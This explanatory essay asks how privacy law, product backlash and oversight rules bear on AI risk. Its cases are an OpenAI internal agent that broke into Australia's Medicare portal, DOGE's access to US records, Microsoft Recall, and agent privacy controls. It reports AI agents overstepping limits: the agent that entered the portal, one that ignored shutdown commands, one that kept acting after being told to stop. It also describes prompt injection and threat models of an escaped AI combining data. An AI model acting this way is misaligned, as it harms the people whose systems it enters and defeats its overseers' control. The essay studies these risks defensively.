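In everyday language it was, because the agent opened files that their owner had not made public, but in law it probably wasn't. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The Australian government has said the same about personal information, though it relied partly on OpenAI to know what the agent had done.

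Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, part of the Privacy Act 1988, sets the notification rules for breaches of personal information that are likely to cause serious harm. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, enforces it. In 2024, hackers attacked MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, exposing the details of about 12.9 million people. The OAIC then opened preliminary inquiries to check that the company was complying (OAIC, *Statement on MediSecure data breach*, 2024).

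The OAIC does not appear to have taken any public action over the Medicare portal. It did not help run the government's review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists the reviewing bodies as the prime minister's department, the cyber security coordinator, the Office of AI, the signals intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. If no personal information was involved, the OAIC had little to enforce.

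Criminal law had no more effect. Federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The notification rules would have fitted this case badly even if the portal had held patient records, because they place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data. Services Australia could not report an intrusion it hadn't noticed. OpenAI knew about the intrusion for a month, but the duty would not have applied to it because it was not the holder. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could choose whether to tell the authorities.

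The case also gives some support to storing data separately. The agent got through the portal's defences but found spending figures, because the government had put only summary statistics on the public-facing system, not the records behind them. If patients' claims had been on the same server, the same flaw might have exposed them. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the 2022 breach at Medibank, a private health insurer, compromised the personal and health claims data of around 9.7 million current and former customers. However, this is only one case, and the agent was looking for spending data, so one looking for patient records might have kept searching.

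### What Australia plans to require

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review but did not publish the findings. One is to consider compulsory AI safety reporting with a deadline, covering "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Unlike a privacy rule, such a requirement would apply even if an agent handled no personal information. Another is to explore legal protection for companies that report promptly, including about near misses.

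A third recommendation would have officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that took no reasonable steps to avoid harm done by its AI model. Albanese also announced a regulator with the power to impose large penalties. These are only intentions for now. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations create no duty and set no starting date, and the government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

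A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Under a 72-hour limit starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But the agent's visit would still have gone unnoticed from June to August.

Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said this had let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. These changes are directly relevant to loss of control, and OpenAI made them after a public scandal, without an order from any privacy regulator.

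### Is delay worth anything?

Data protection law has done little to limit dangerous AI abilities. The Canadian case changed notices, export tools and the handling of training data. A European authority can temporarily take a chatbot off the market, but the developer keeps the model, the computers and the staff. None of these measures removes an agent's ability to find flaws in software, the ability that mattered in the Medicare portal case.

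Supporters of data protection could reply that this is the wrong standard. Few AI rules make a company justify what it does before it acts, but the legitimate interest test does so for personal data. People who fear a catastrophe want a similar rule for dangerous models, requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. European data protection authorities already have inspectors, powers to stop processing and years of practice dealing with large technology companies. Australia, by contrast, had to start designing its AI regulator after an agent had already gained access to a government server.

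Delay can also help if someone uses the time. For example, outside testers could find a flaw before millions of people depend on the product. Postponing a launch helps less with risks that arise inside the company, because an agent can do damage during training and testing. OpenAI's agent was internal, so postponing the release of a public chatbot would not have kept the agent out of the portal.

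The effect of enforceable duties on a company's behaviour also depends on the penalty. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that AI companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. The GDPR partly answers his objection because its 4% ceiling on fines rises with a company's turnover. A company may worry more about an order to stop processing data than about a fine, because it can't pay and carry on. But a data protection authority can give that order only when personal data is involved, and the next AI agent to enter a control system may not process any.

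## Can privacy law keep government databases apart?

The United States has no federal data protection authority like those in Europe, but the Privacy Act of 1974 governs what the government may do with its own files about people. Congress passed it after the Watergate scandal, worried about enemies lists, spying on activists and the power of computers to make such abuses worse, as Schwartz and Trujillo of the EFF recall in *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (2026). In 2025 the Trump administration began joining files that agencies had kept separate, and people sued. Their cases are the best test so far of whether such a law can keep files apart when the government wants to join them.

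### The rules and their exceptions

Under the Privacy Act, a federal agency may not disclose a person's record, even to another agency, without that person's written consent, but the Act lists about a dozen exceptions. One lets an agency disclose a record to its own employees who "have a need for the record in the performance of their duties", as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson quotes in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025).

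The "routine use" exception weakens the separation most. The Act defines a routine use as one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. To create one, an agency publishes a notice in the government's official journal and invites comments for 30 days, which it has to read but doesn't have to follow. As with purpose limitation in Europe, the organisation that wants to use the data writes the purpose. A student loan office could, for example, announce that it will routinely share borrowers' files with any agency that is looking for overpayments.

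In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching, the automated comparison of two sets of records. Agencies must first sign an agreement that states the purpose, the legal authority, the records involved and how long they will keep the results, and a board inside each agency must approve it. If a match suggests that someone is cheating, the agency must normally check the result and let the person contest it before cutting off a payment. The rules mainly cover benefits and the government's own payroll and personnel files, so comparisons made for other reasons can fall outside them.

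All of this is paperwork. An official who has the password can open a database whether or not anyone has signed an agreement.

### What the government joined

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary body whose best-known figure was Elon Musk. He ordered agencies to give it access to all their unclassified records and systems, as far as the law allowed. By 6 March, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds the files of tens of millions of current and former federal workers and job applicants, had given 20 DOGE people access to at least 14 systems. According to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*, nearly all of them got administrator rights, some before they had finished the required security and privacy training. OPM's own database administrators temporarily lost access.

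Trump extended the policy on 20 March with an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025). According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), agency heads were to allow unclassified records to be shared and consolidated within and between agencies, and to get "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money.

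The clearest case of joined records is SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system. For decades, officials used it to check the immigration status of benefits applicants one at a time. In May 2025, DHS linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states check whole voter lists for noncitizens. The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes how a query works. A state uploads a voter's name, date of birth, or full or partial Social Security number. SAVE automatically forwards this to the Social Security Administration (SSA), which looks for a match and sends DHS the person's full name, date of birth, full Social Security number and citizenship status. The state gets back either a confirmation of citizenship or a request for more information.

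So DHS can link two databases without merging them. When a state submits part of a Social Security number, SSA also gives DHS the whole number, which is more than the query requires. By April 2026, states had used the system to check more than 60 million voters, according to NHPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026).

The DHS agency that runs SAVE also has a lesser-known "data lake" that comes closer to a single store of government records. It holds records that may contain information about immigrants. According to Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*, these include millions of Americans' Social Security numbers along with biometric, tax, employment and medical records.

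### How long the courts kept the files apart

Unions and an advocacy group sued the Social Security Administration in February 2025 to keep the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) out of its records, which include bank details and medical histories. A federal judge in Maryland blocked access in March, then allowed DOGE anonymized data, plus specific records that identified people if it explained in writing why it needed them. On 6 June the Supreme Court suspended that order while the case continued. The majority gave no detailed reasons. Justice Jackson objected that the government had never shown why it needed everyone's unredacted records at once.

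In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted that the Social Security Administration (SSA) had given the court some incorrect information. According to FedScoop's *DOGE likely violated order on Social Security data, court filing shows*, DOGE staff had shared data through a server that SSA had not approved, and SSA could not tell what data they had put there or whether it still existed. One DOGE staff member had also signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. SSA did not discover the agreement until eight months later.

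The federal appeals court called the admissions "alarming" in April 2026 but threw out the Maryland judge's order. It said it was bound by the Supreme Court's decision and had to judge the order on the evidence from 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount*, it also reasoned that the plaintiffs did not need emergency protection because they could later win money or have the data deleted. Those remedies may be fair to a person whose address leaked, but they would be little use against an AI that had already copied the records or acted on them. Neither court decided whether DOGE's access was legal.

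The plaintiffs did better over the personnel files. On 20 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had violated the Privacy Act. OPM had mostly granted DOGE access in case it was needed for future projects, and Cote found that modernizing computer systems doesn't necessarily require confidential personal data. A lawyer for the workers told FedScoop that by then many of the DOGE staff had left and OPM had withdrawn their access (*OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*).

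The SAVE link ran for 13 months before Judge Sparkle Sooknanan stopped it in June 2026. She found that it violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, in a case brought by the League of Women Voters, EPIC and others. She wrote that Congress had long ago passed safeguards against exactly this kind of "centralized data bank", according to MeriTalk's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration Expansion of SAVE Verification Database*. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend her ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments only after losing. Three weeks later, on 25 September, the Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

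This time the majority gave its reasons, which matter more for the Privacy Act than the 2025 order does. A 1996 immigration law forbids any official or agency to restrict the sharing of citizenship information with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority concluded that this "likely supersedes" disclosure limits in other laws, including the Privacy Act. Jackson replied that the 1996 law bars only restrictions that officials create themselves, not those Congress enacted. The order is provisional and the appeal continues. But if the majority's reading holds, one phrase in another law can override the Privacy Act's limits for one kind of record, and Congress could use the same phrase for any other kind.

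| Records | Joined or opened | Court limits | Latest ruling by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel files (DOGE) | January 2025 | Preliminary order from June 2025 | Access was unlawful; remedy undecided |
| Social Security files (DOGE) | Early 2025 | March to June 2025 | Order thrown out; the unions may demand evidence |
| Social Security link to SAVE | May 2025 | June to September 2026 | Link restored during the appeal |

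The statutes did not prevent any of these three projects, but they slowed two of them for about three months each and produced a detailed public record. Without the Social Security lawsuit, the unapproved server might never have become public. The Privacy Act may also have deterred other projects, which no court case would show. But a safeguard against catastrophe has to work before the data moves, and Cote's final ruling came 21 months after OPM first opened its files.

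Cote doubted that better procedures would solve this, writing that even the most rigorous "cannot secure compliance by those willing to disregard them". Objections from officials inside the agencies are an earlier safeguard, but this also looks weak. According to FedScoop's *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access*, EPIC alleges in a separate lawsuit over Treasury and OPM data that staff who protested lost their jobs. OPB's *As DOJ prepares to share state voter data with DHS* (2026) reports that a key privacy officer at the Justice Department resigned as the department prepared to share the data.

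### How close is this to an integrating AI?

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) case is the closest real example of the data store that an AI combining government records would need. One person's administrator account at OPM could open many systems, and an AI agent running under that account could open them too, even if OPM stored the files separately.

Some of the access may have allowed more than reading data. EPIC's complaint alleges that Musk's representatives got "full access" to the Treasury's payment systems. If so, the same people held both private data and a means of acting on the economy, two of the three things that an integrating AI would combine. The government's motion to dismiss failed, which lets EPIC try to prove its allegations but does not establish that they are true.

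The evidence that anyone ran AI on the joined data is much weaker. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told a House committee in June 2025 that DOGE was copying huge federal databases and "processing them with AI", according to Schneier on Security's *Schneier Tries to Rip the Rose-Colored AI Glasses* (2025). In April 2025, 48 lawmakers raised concerns about unauthorized AI systems, News From The States reports. Marwick and Chen, in *Our Statement to the House Oversight Committee*, accuse DOGE of deploying untested AI at scale. These are critics' claims, and the rulings did not settle them because they depended on who had access and whether the law allowed it. The SAVE query is a lookup that needs no AI.

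Schneier also advised Congress to assume that America's adversaries have copies of everything DOGE took. That's a sensible precaution, but it isn't a finding. An OPM investigation in 2026 found no sign that DOGE staff had copied the plaintiffs' data out of its systems, though OPM was investigating itself.

### What EFF asked Congress for

The EFF represents the federal workers in the OPM case. Its policy analyst Matthew Guariglia also testified about its concerns over government AI before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity in June 2026. In his written *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), he says that Americans' privacy used to depend on how much work it took to surveil someone. AI removes most of that work. For example, it could infer that someone belongs to a mosque from their visits to its website, their reactions to its posts and their phone's location during prayers.

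Guariglia wants Congress to reduce what the government collects. He asks Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. He also wants Congress to reform Section 702, the law under which the National Security Agency (NSA) obtains communications from technology companies. He asks for less secrecy about how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, and objects to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow any use of its technology, including mass surveillance.

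These measures would reduce the amount of new data the government gets, but they would do little about records that agencies already hold. The statement doesn't mention DOGE or the Privacy Act, which is a little odd given the EFF's own lawsuit, though the hearing was about AI and critical infrastructure.

Other parts of the testimony would appeal more to someone who fears a catastrophe. Guariglia urges the government to disclose the software flaws it finds instead of saving them for spying. The NSA kept a flaw known as EternalBlue secret, and hostile groups later exploited it. He argues that as AI makes flaws easier to find, others will discover the same ones sooner, which strengthens the case for fixing them over keeping them secret. He also wants agencies to install updates promptly and retire old software. These measures would make it harder for an escaped AI to break into computer systems.

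But he opposes any limit on which models a company may release, and says that securing government systems can effectively address AI's new security risks. More secure government computers would not stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen. Anyone who wants developers to prove a model safe before release will find this part of his testimony hard to accept.

Congress has conflicting proposals on joining government records. *H.R. 6749* (2025) would write Trump's order against data silos into law. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker unveils plan for sweeping overhaul of Privacy Act* reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, published a 68-page plan in February 2026 to overhaul the Privacy Act, which the plan describes as "doubtless failing".

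### The case for joining records

Governments have good reasons to compare records. Someone who claims benefits under a dead person's name is easier to catch if the benefits office can see the register of deaths. David Maimon, a fraud researcher at Georgia State University, told Congress that criminals "exploit the seams between agencies" because each programme builds its own defences, according to FedScoop's *Federal response needed to fight AI-fueled digital identity fraud, panel says*. Keeping databases apart therefore harms some people, including taxpayers and victims of identity theft.

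This is a good argument for matching records but a weaker one for opening whole databases. According to a former SSA official, the agency's fraud reviewers normally start with anonymized data and see named records only for the entries that look suspicious. The Maryland judge's order would have let DOGE work in much the same way.

Errors also spread when agencies join records that they collected for other purposes. Social Security files may still list people as foreigners after they have become citizens. Texas ran its voters through SAVE and identified 2,724 possible noncitizens, but county officials confirmed that at least 578 of them, or 21%, were citizens. *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026) appeared on a site that campaigns against the programme, but it takes these figures from the state's own announcements. Officials who treat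 such a list as proof can take the vote away from people who are entitled to it.

The other reply, that a merged database is not an AI out of control, is correct. A database has no aims, and people who answered to an elected president did everything described here. The episode is much more like rulers misusing an obedient AI than an AI escaping control. Someone would still have to connect an AI agent to the data lake and give it permission to act.

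The Privacy Act would probably do little to stop an agency from running an AI system on records it already holds. The Act restricts disclosure to people and to other agencies, and this use may not disclose the records to anyone. Trahan argues that the lawmakers who wrote the Act "did not, and could not" have planned for AI. They were thinking of clerks, who could open only a limited number of files in a day.

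## What did the backlash against Microsoft Recall change?

The Privacy Act restricts what federal agencies do with their files, but not what a software company records on a person's computer. On 20 May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that would record nearly everything on the screen. Customers and security researchers objected so strongly that Microsoft soon withdrew it and spent most of a year rebuilding it. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk based on Signal's analysis, Tiwari and Whittaker say that only public outrage made Microsoft redesign it. Privacy campaigners now hope to force a similar redesign of AI agents, which can see as much as Recall and can also act on what they see.

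### How Recall gets past encryption

Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds. Software on the same computer extracts the text from each picture and saves it in a database that the user can search. Someone who can't remember where they saw a cheap hotel last month can type "hotel" to find the screenshot. According to AdGuard's *Microsoft’s Recall feature is still threat to privacy despite recent tweaks*, Microsoft expected three months of screenshots to take up about 25 gigabytes, all stored on the computer rather than on Microsoft's servers.

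End-to-end encryption protects a message on its way from one person to another. Suppose a source sends a journalist a name over Signal. The journalist's laptop has to decrypt the message for her to read it, and Recall then takes a screenshot of the name, although the encryption has worked as it should. If the source set the message to disappear after an hour, Signal deletes its own copy but Recall keeps the screenshot. This can happen even if the source has never used Recall or Windows.

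Recall also brings together information that people normally keep apart. A bank's website, a doctor's letter and a private chat usually sit in different places with different passwords, but they all appear on the same screen, so anyone who gets into Recall's database gets a piece of each. An AI that escaped control could find private facts and the occasional visible password there, instead of having to gather them one app at a time.

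### Withdrawal and redesign

By 1 June 2024, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont had shown how easily a thief could take Recall's database. Willison (2024) points out that all the extracted text went into one file, so malicious software only had to steal that file. When Beaumont tried this with an ordinary data-stealing program, Microsoft's security software detected the program, but its automatic response came too late. In posts quoted in Tsai's *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall*, Beaumont adds that the text was unencrypted and that a thief could read it without administrator rights.

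Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced the first changes on 7 June. Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, encrypt its database, and require Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in check that uses a face, fingerprint or PIN. In September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) set out the new design in detail. Engadget's *Microsoft explains how it's tackling security and privacy for Recall* reports that Recall keeps screenshots in "enclaves", sealed areas of memory that other programs are not supposed to read. Microsoft postponed the release again on 31 October. In April 2025, Recall reached buyers of Copilot+ PCs, a newer class of computer with a chip for running AI.

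| | Announced in May 2024 | Released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | On | Off |
| Stored data | Readable text | Encrypted |
| Check before opening | None | Windows Hello |
| Card numbers and similar details | No automatic filter | A filter that misses some |
| What Recall can see | The whole screen, with some exclusions | The whole screen, with some exclusions |

Users can now also remove Recall completely. These improvements would make things much harder for the data thief in Beaumont's test. Engadget's *Microsoft's Recall and improved Windows search start rolling out* welcomed them but found it worrying that Microsoft made them only after widespread condemnation.

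The backlash hardly changed what Recall can capture. Recall is still a single component that can capture whatever any app displays, unless the user or the app excludes it. Microsoft made the database harder to steal and began asking users for permission before creating it, but didn't divide the database or limit it to one kind of activity.

### Signal, Brave and AdGuard block it

Signal made its window appear blank in Recall's screenshots without waiting for Microsoft to change Recall. Its Windows 11 app now turns on a copy-protection flag by default, according to its announcement of 21 May 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025). Film companies use the same flag to stop people from taking screenshots of movies.

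Signal had to borrow this trick because Microsoft gave app developers no proper way to opt out of Recall. Microsoft had excluded private browser windows, but not private messengers. The flag blocks every screenshot, including those the user wants, and may stop some screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight from working properly. Signal therefore lets users turn it off after a warning.

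In July the Brave web browser and AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, also began to block Recall by default. Brave didn't want browsing history to end up in a permanent database, and said Signal had partly inspired its decision, according to Engadget's *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default*. Both companies let users switch Recall back on.

Each of these blocks protects only the computer it runs on. Suppose each of the ten members of a group chat has a 5% chance of using a computer that records it. The chance that at least one does is about 40% (one minus 0.95 to the tenth power). If one member's computer records the chat, the other nine never see Microsoft's consent screen. A default in every copy of an app, like Signal's, protects them better than ten separate choices would.

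The new encryption has limits too. In 2026, Alexander Hagenah, a Swiss technology executive who had broken into the original version of Recall, published a tool that extracts data from the rebuilt one. He claims that any malicious program running on the user's computer can copy Recall's screenshots as they pass through memory, according to Mehr News' *ردیابی باگ در اپ اسکرین شات مایکروسافت*, a Persian summary of a GeekWire report. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that the method needs only an ordinary Windows login, and that Microsoft says the feature is working as designed.

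Microsoft has a point, since Recall must decrypt a picture to show it to its owner. But Signal's messages are exposed to Recall for the same reason, since they must be decrypted to be read. An AI agent that runs under the user's login would presumably have much the same access as Hagenah's tool.

### How far Microsoft retreated in 2026

In January 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported that Microsoft was reconsidering AI in Windows after complaints that it had put buttons for Copilot, its AI assistant, almost everywhere. Unnamed sources said the company thought Recall had failed in its current form, but that it might still develop the idea further, possibly under another name.

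Microsoft has confirmed only part of this. In *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), published on 20 March, it promised fewer "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. In a July progress report, *Windows quality* (2026), it said it was simplifying AI throughout Windows. Neither post mentions Recall. Removing a Copilot button from Notepad makes Windows less annoying but doesn't necessarily reduce what any AI system can read.

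In October, Microsoft was testing a product that would go further. *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes an app that lets people save selected items and search them later, without automatically recording the screen. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* calls it Context Vault. If it replaced Recall, the database would hold what people chose to save instead of everything they looked at. Microsoft hasn't released it or said that it will replace Recall.

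Microsoft is still building agents into Windows. In November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote that the system would become an "agentic OS" and received thousands of mostly hostile replies. But Windows Central's sources said work on Agentic Workspace, one of Microsoft's agent projects, was continuing as planned. At its 2026 developer conference, Microsoft presented Project Solara, an operating system in which agents replace apps as the main way to use a computer.

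### Why Signal sees agents as a bigger threat

An operating system used to allocate memory and run programs, mostly regardless of what was in them. Tiwari and Whittaker argue that built-in agents make it monitor people, anticipate what they want and act across all their apps. Software at this level can access more than an app can. LeVasseur (2026), in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a response to the talk, notes that surveillance built into the hardware would cover everyone who uses the machine.

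Whittaker's favourite examples are errands, such as arranging an event. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that Copilot would do people's Christmas shopping after listening to the family group chat for what everyone wants. Whittaker replied that Copilot would need the same kind of broad access, including to her Signal messages, and the ability to write to her siblings on her behalf. She called this "a kind of a backdoor" into Signal, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*.

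Calling this a backdoor is a stretch in one respect, because a backdoor usually lets someone in without the owner's knowledge, and this user would have chosen to give Copilot access. But her siblings would not have, and the agent would read their messages too.

Agents also give outsiders a new way to reach private data. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads it follows them. A shopping site could contain text telling the agent to forward the family chat to a stranger. Whittaker expects attackers to try this first against encrypted messengers. A hijacked agent could do the same damage as an AI with aims of its own, given the same access.

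Whittaker calls AI agents an existential threat to Signal and other app developers in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025). She means a threat to the survival of private software, not of humanity. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, says in the same article that its AI features work only when people choose to use them and that its assistant can't read messages unless someone sends them to it. If that is accurate, an assistant inside a messaging app can have much narrower access than an agent that runs the whole phone.

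### What Fight for the Future wants

Fight for the Future (2026) launched a campaign against such agents on 12 March 2026, warning that they endanger activists who organise over Signal. Its open letter, Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES*, addresses Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The demands that would most limit an agent's access are:

- a signal that lets app developers block agents, which users cannot override
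- a "human only mode" that shuts agents out of the whole device with one click
- separate permission for each app, with regular reminders to review it
- access only to the data that a request requires
- consent from everyone in a chat before an agent sends its contents to a company's servers
- independent audits, for which the letter holds up Apple Intelligence as an example

The letter also calls for agents to run on the user's device where possible and to encrypt anything they send elsewhere, which would make it harder for AI providers to watch for misuse.

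The campaign exaggerates in places, as when it says, without giving a count, that most agents are designed to read and save everything on the screen. Some of its concerns are surprisingly close to those of people who fear losing control of AI. A working paper that Fight for the Future (2026) released on 31 March lists "goal misalignment" as one of three privacy problems with agents, alongside bulk data collection and weak security. For example, an agent might give away data its user would have kept private because that seemed the quickest way to finish a task. The group's campaigns director, Lia Holland, also mentions an agent that ignored commands from Meta's head of safety and alignment, who had to shut it down by hand.

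None of the six companies appears to have accepted all the demands. The best account of what they and others offer is *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, an October 2026 audit of the documented settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Users could opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising in 14 of the 29 products where this was relevant. Only six of the 30 products let users stop company staff and contractors from reviewing their data. Companies stated the default for just 40% of the settings and actions audited, so people often can't tell what an agent does if they leave the settings alone. The audit did not test whether the controls work.

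### How to limit an agent's access

An app can keep agents out only if the operating system gives it an official way to do so and blocks every route an agent might use, such as screenshots, stored files and the accessibility features that read text aloud. Signal's copy-protection flag blocks only screenshots.

Tiwari and Whittaker would block agents from sensitive apps by default but let users grant access. Fight for the Future wants a block that users can't lift. The stricter version could stop a blind person from using an AI assistant to read their messages aloud. But it would protect better against a manipulative agent, which could otherwise persuade its user to grant access.

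Limiting an agent to the data its task requires is harder, because someone has to decide which data that is. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a holiday with friends, and one friend has mentioned in a chat that she is pregnant and shouldn't fly. The agent needs to know this, but it is sensitive medical information about someone who never asked for an agent. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* calls this the semantic boundary problem and treats it as unsolved.

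AirGapAgent, an earlier design that the paper describes, puts a filter between the data and the agent. The filter is a separate component that passes on only the data the task needs, so an outsider who tricks the agent can't extract anything the filter held back. Other designs make outgoing data less specific and force incoming messages into a fixed format, which leaves less room for hidden instructions.

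The paper's eight prototypes show how some of this could work. In one, a productivity assistant has permission to read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks the user's behaviour. The assistant can use both immediately unless controls keep them off until the user approves them. This is directly relevant to an integrating AI, which could also gain its access through a series of small updates.

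Another prototype books a weekend trip. Without controls, the agent takes four of its six actions without the user's approval. The controls make it ask before doing anything the user hasn't already allowed, and it doesn't act if the user doesn't answer. This is safer, but a user who leaves the agent running overnight may wake up to a list of questions instead of a booked flight.

In four of the prototypes, the user got the same itinerary, medical answer, search results or edited email with the controls on as with them off. These are demonstrations of particular tasks, and the paper does not report how often private data leaked through or give a general measure of lost usefulness. The prototypes were also not tested with an agent that was trying to get around its controls.

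Some of the controls would do little against such an agent. In the web search prototype, software works out from a person's searches that they may be anxious or short of money, then discards that conclusion instead of saving it to a profile. This satisfies a privacy preference, but the system has still made the inference. In the product research prototype, websites that respect the user's preference stop logging the agent's visits, but the AI provider's log stays almost unchanged.

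Enforcement is also a basic problem. Users can check that an agent has deleted the data if it runs on their own computer, but they have to trust the company if it runs overnight on the company's servers. The main protocols through which agents exchange data with tools and each other don't yet have a standard field for privacy preferences, so one agent can hand a task to another without passing on what the user refused.

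### Limited access, or just a consent screen?

The backlash mostly led Microsoft to ask for users' consent before giving Recall the same access to their screens. During setup, Windows shows a page with the buttons "Yes, save" and "No, don't save" (TechPowerUp, 2024). If the user clicks yes, Recall captures almost the whole screen.

Even so, the consent screen probably reduces the risk a little. If nobody has turned Recall on, the computer has no Recall database for an escaped AI to find, which is safer than having a better-protected one. The size of the effect is unknown. The BL:UF reports that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers can run Recall, but that figure doesn't show how many people use it. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many people let an agent work across all their apps.

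Consent is likely to protect people less well from agents than from Recall. People can refuse Recall and still use Windows as before, but an agent can't arrange a meeting without access to the calendar, so people who install one will have a strong reason to grant it. The electricity company's staff might approve access to their email on the first day to save time, and the agent would still have it two years later. If its aims had gone wrong by then, it could read their email without having to break in.

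The blocks by Signal, Brave and AdGuard limit access more directly because they stop Recall from saving certain screenshots. Context Vault could do the same on a larger scale. An agent with full control of the computer could still read Signal messages as they arrived, but it wouldn't find years of them in Recall's database.

Rules that revoke access would help more. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* proposes letting users revoke an agent's access when it finishes a task and forbid it from entering new apps or devices on its own. The paper justifies this by personal autonomy, but Stix and colleagues recommend similar measures to address loss of control. Campaigners have not yet persuaded the big companies to make such controls standard.

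Consumer pressure also works only on products that consumers can refuse. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was an internal system, so it had no customers who could refuse it.

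## When does AI oversight require watching people?

OpenAI searched records of its own tests and training runs to find out what its agent had done in Australia's Medicare portal. It didn't have to read any customer's messages, because the agent was internal. Much of what people call AI monitoring is like this and has little to do with privacy. The serious disputes begin when a company or a government watches the people who use AI.

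### Four things to watch

| What someone watches | Examples | Whose privacy is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Safety tests, records of training runs | Almost nobody's |
| The developer | Audits, incident reports, warnings from staff | Some employees' |
| The hardware | Numbers of chips, who rents them | Mainly companies that rent computing power |
| The users | Prompts, answers, what an agent does for someone | Everyone who uses the model, and people they write about |

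Testing a model before release intrudes little on privacy because the testers can invent the people in the tests. For example, the executive whose affair Anthropic's models discovered in a test was fictional. An auditor who checks whether a developer kept its safety promises may see trade secrets and staff emails, but rarely needs to see the public's chats. The compulsory incident reporting that Australia is considering would also monitor developers. Even tracking the location of chips mostly reveals what companies own.

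After release, it is harder to watch the model without watching its users. The log of the electricity company's complaints agent contains the customers' complaints. If the agent starts opening files it has no reason to open, that log may be the only evidence. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. So someone who fears loss of control has reason to want the logs even if every user is honest.

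### From a flagged message to the police

If someone asks ChatGPT how to cut off a district's electricity, software checks the request first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as harmless and threatening), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Such software can trigger a mild response without involving anyone. For example, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets a question on certain risky topics, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes with harmless requests.

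When OpenAI's software flags an account, trained staff review it. A thriller writer and a saboteur might type the same sentence, so the reviewers also read the surrounding conversation and look at how the person has behaved over time. This makes the judgement fairer, but it also means a stranger reads much more than the sentence that triggered the flag.

The reviewers can dismiss the case or ban the user. If they ban the user, OpenAI tries to close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The person can appeal. Most cases that lead to a penalty go no further. OpenAI investigates a few more deeply and tells the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

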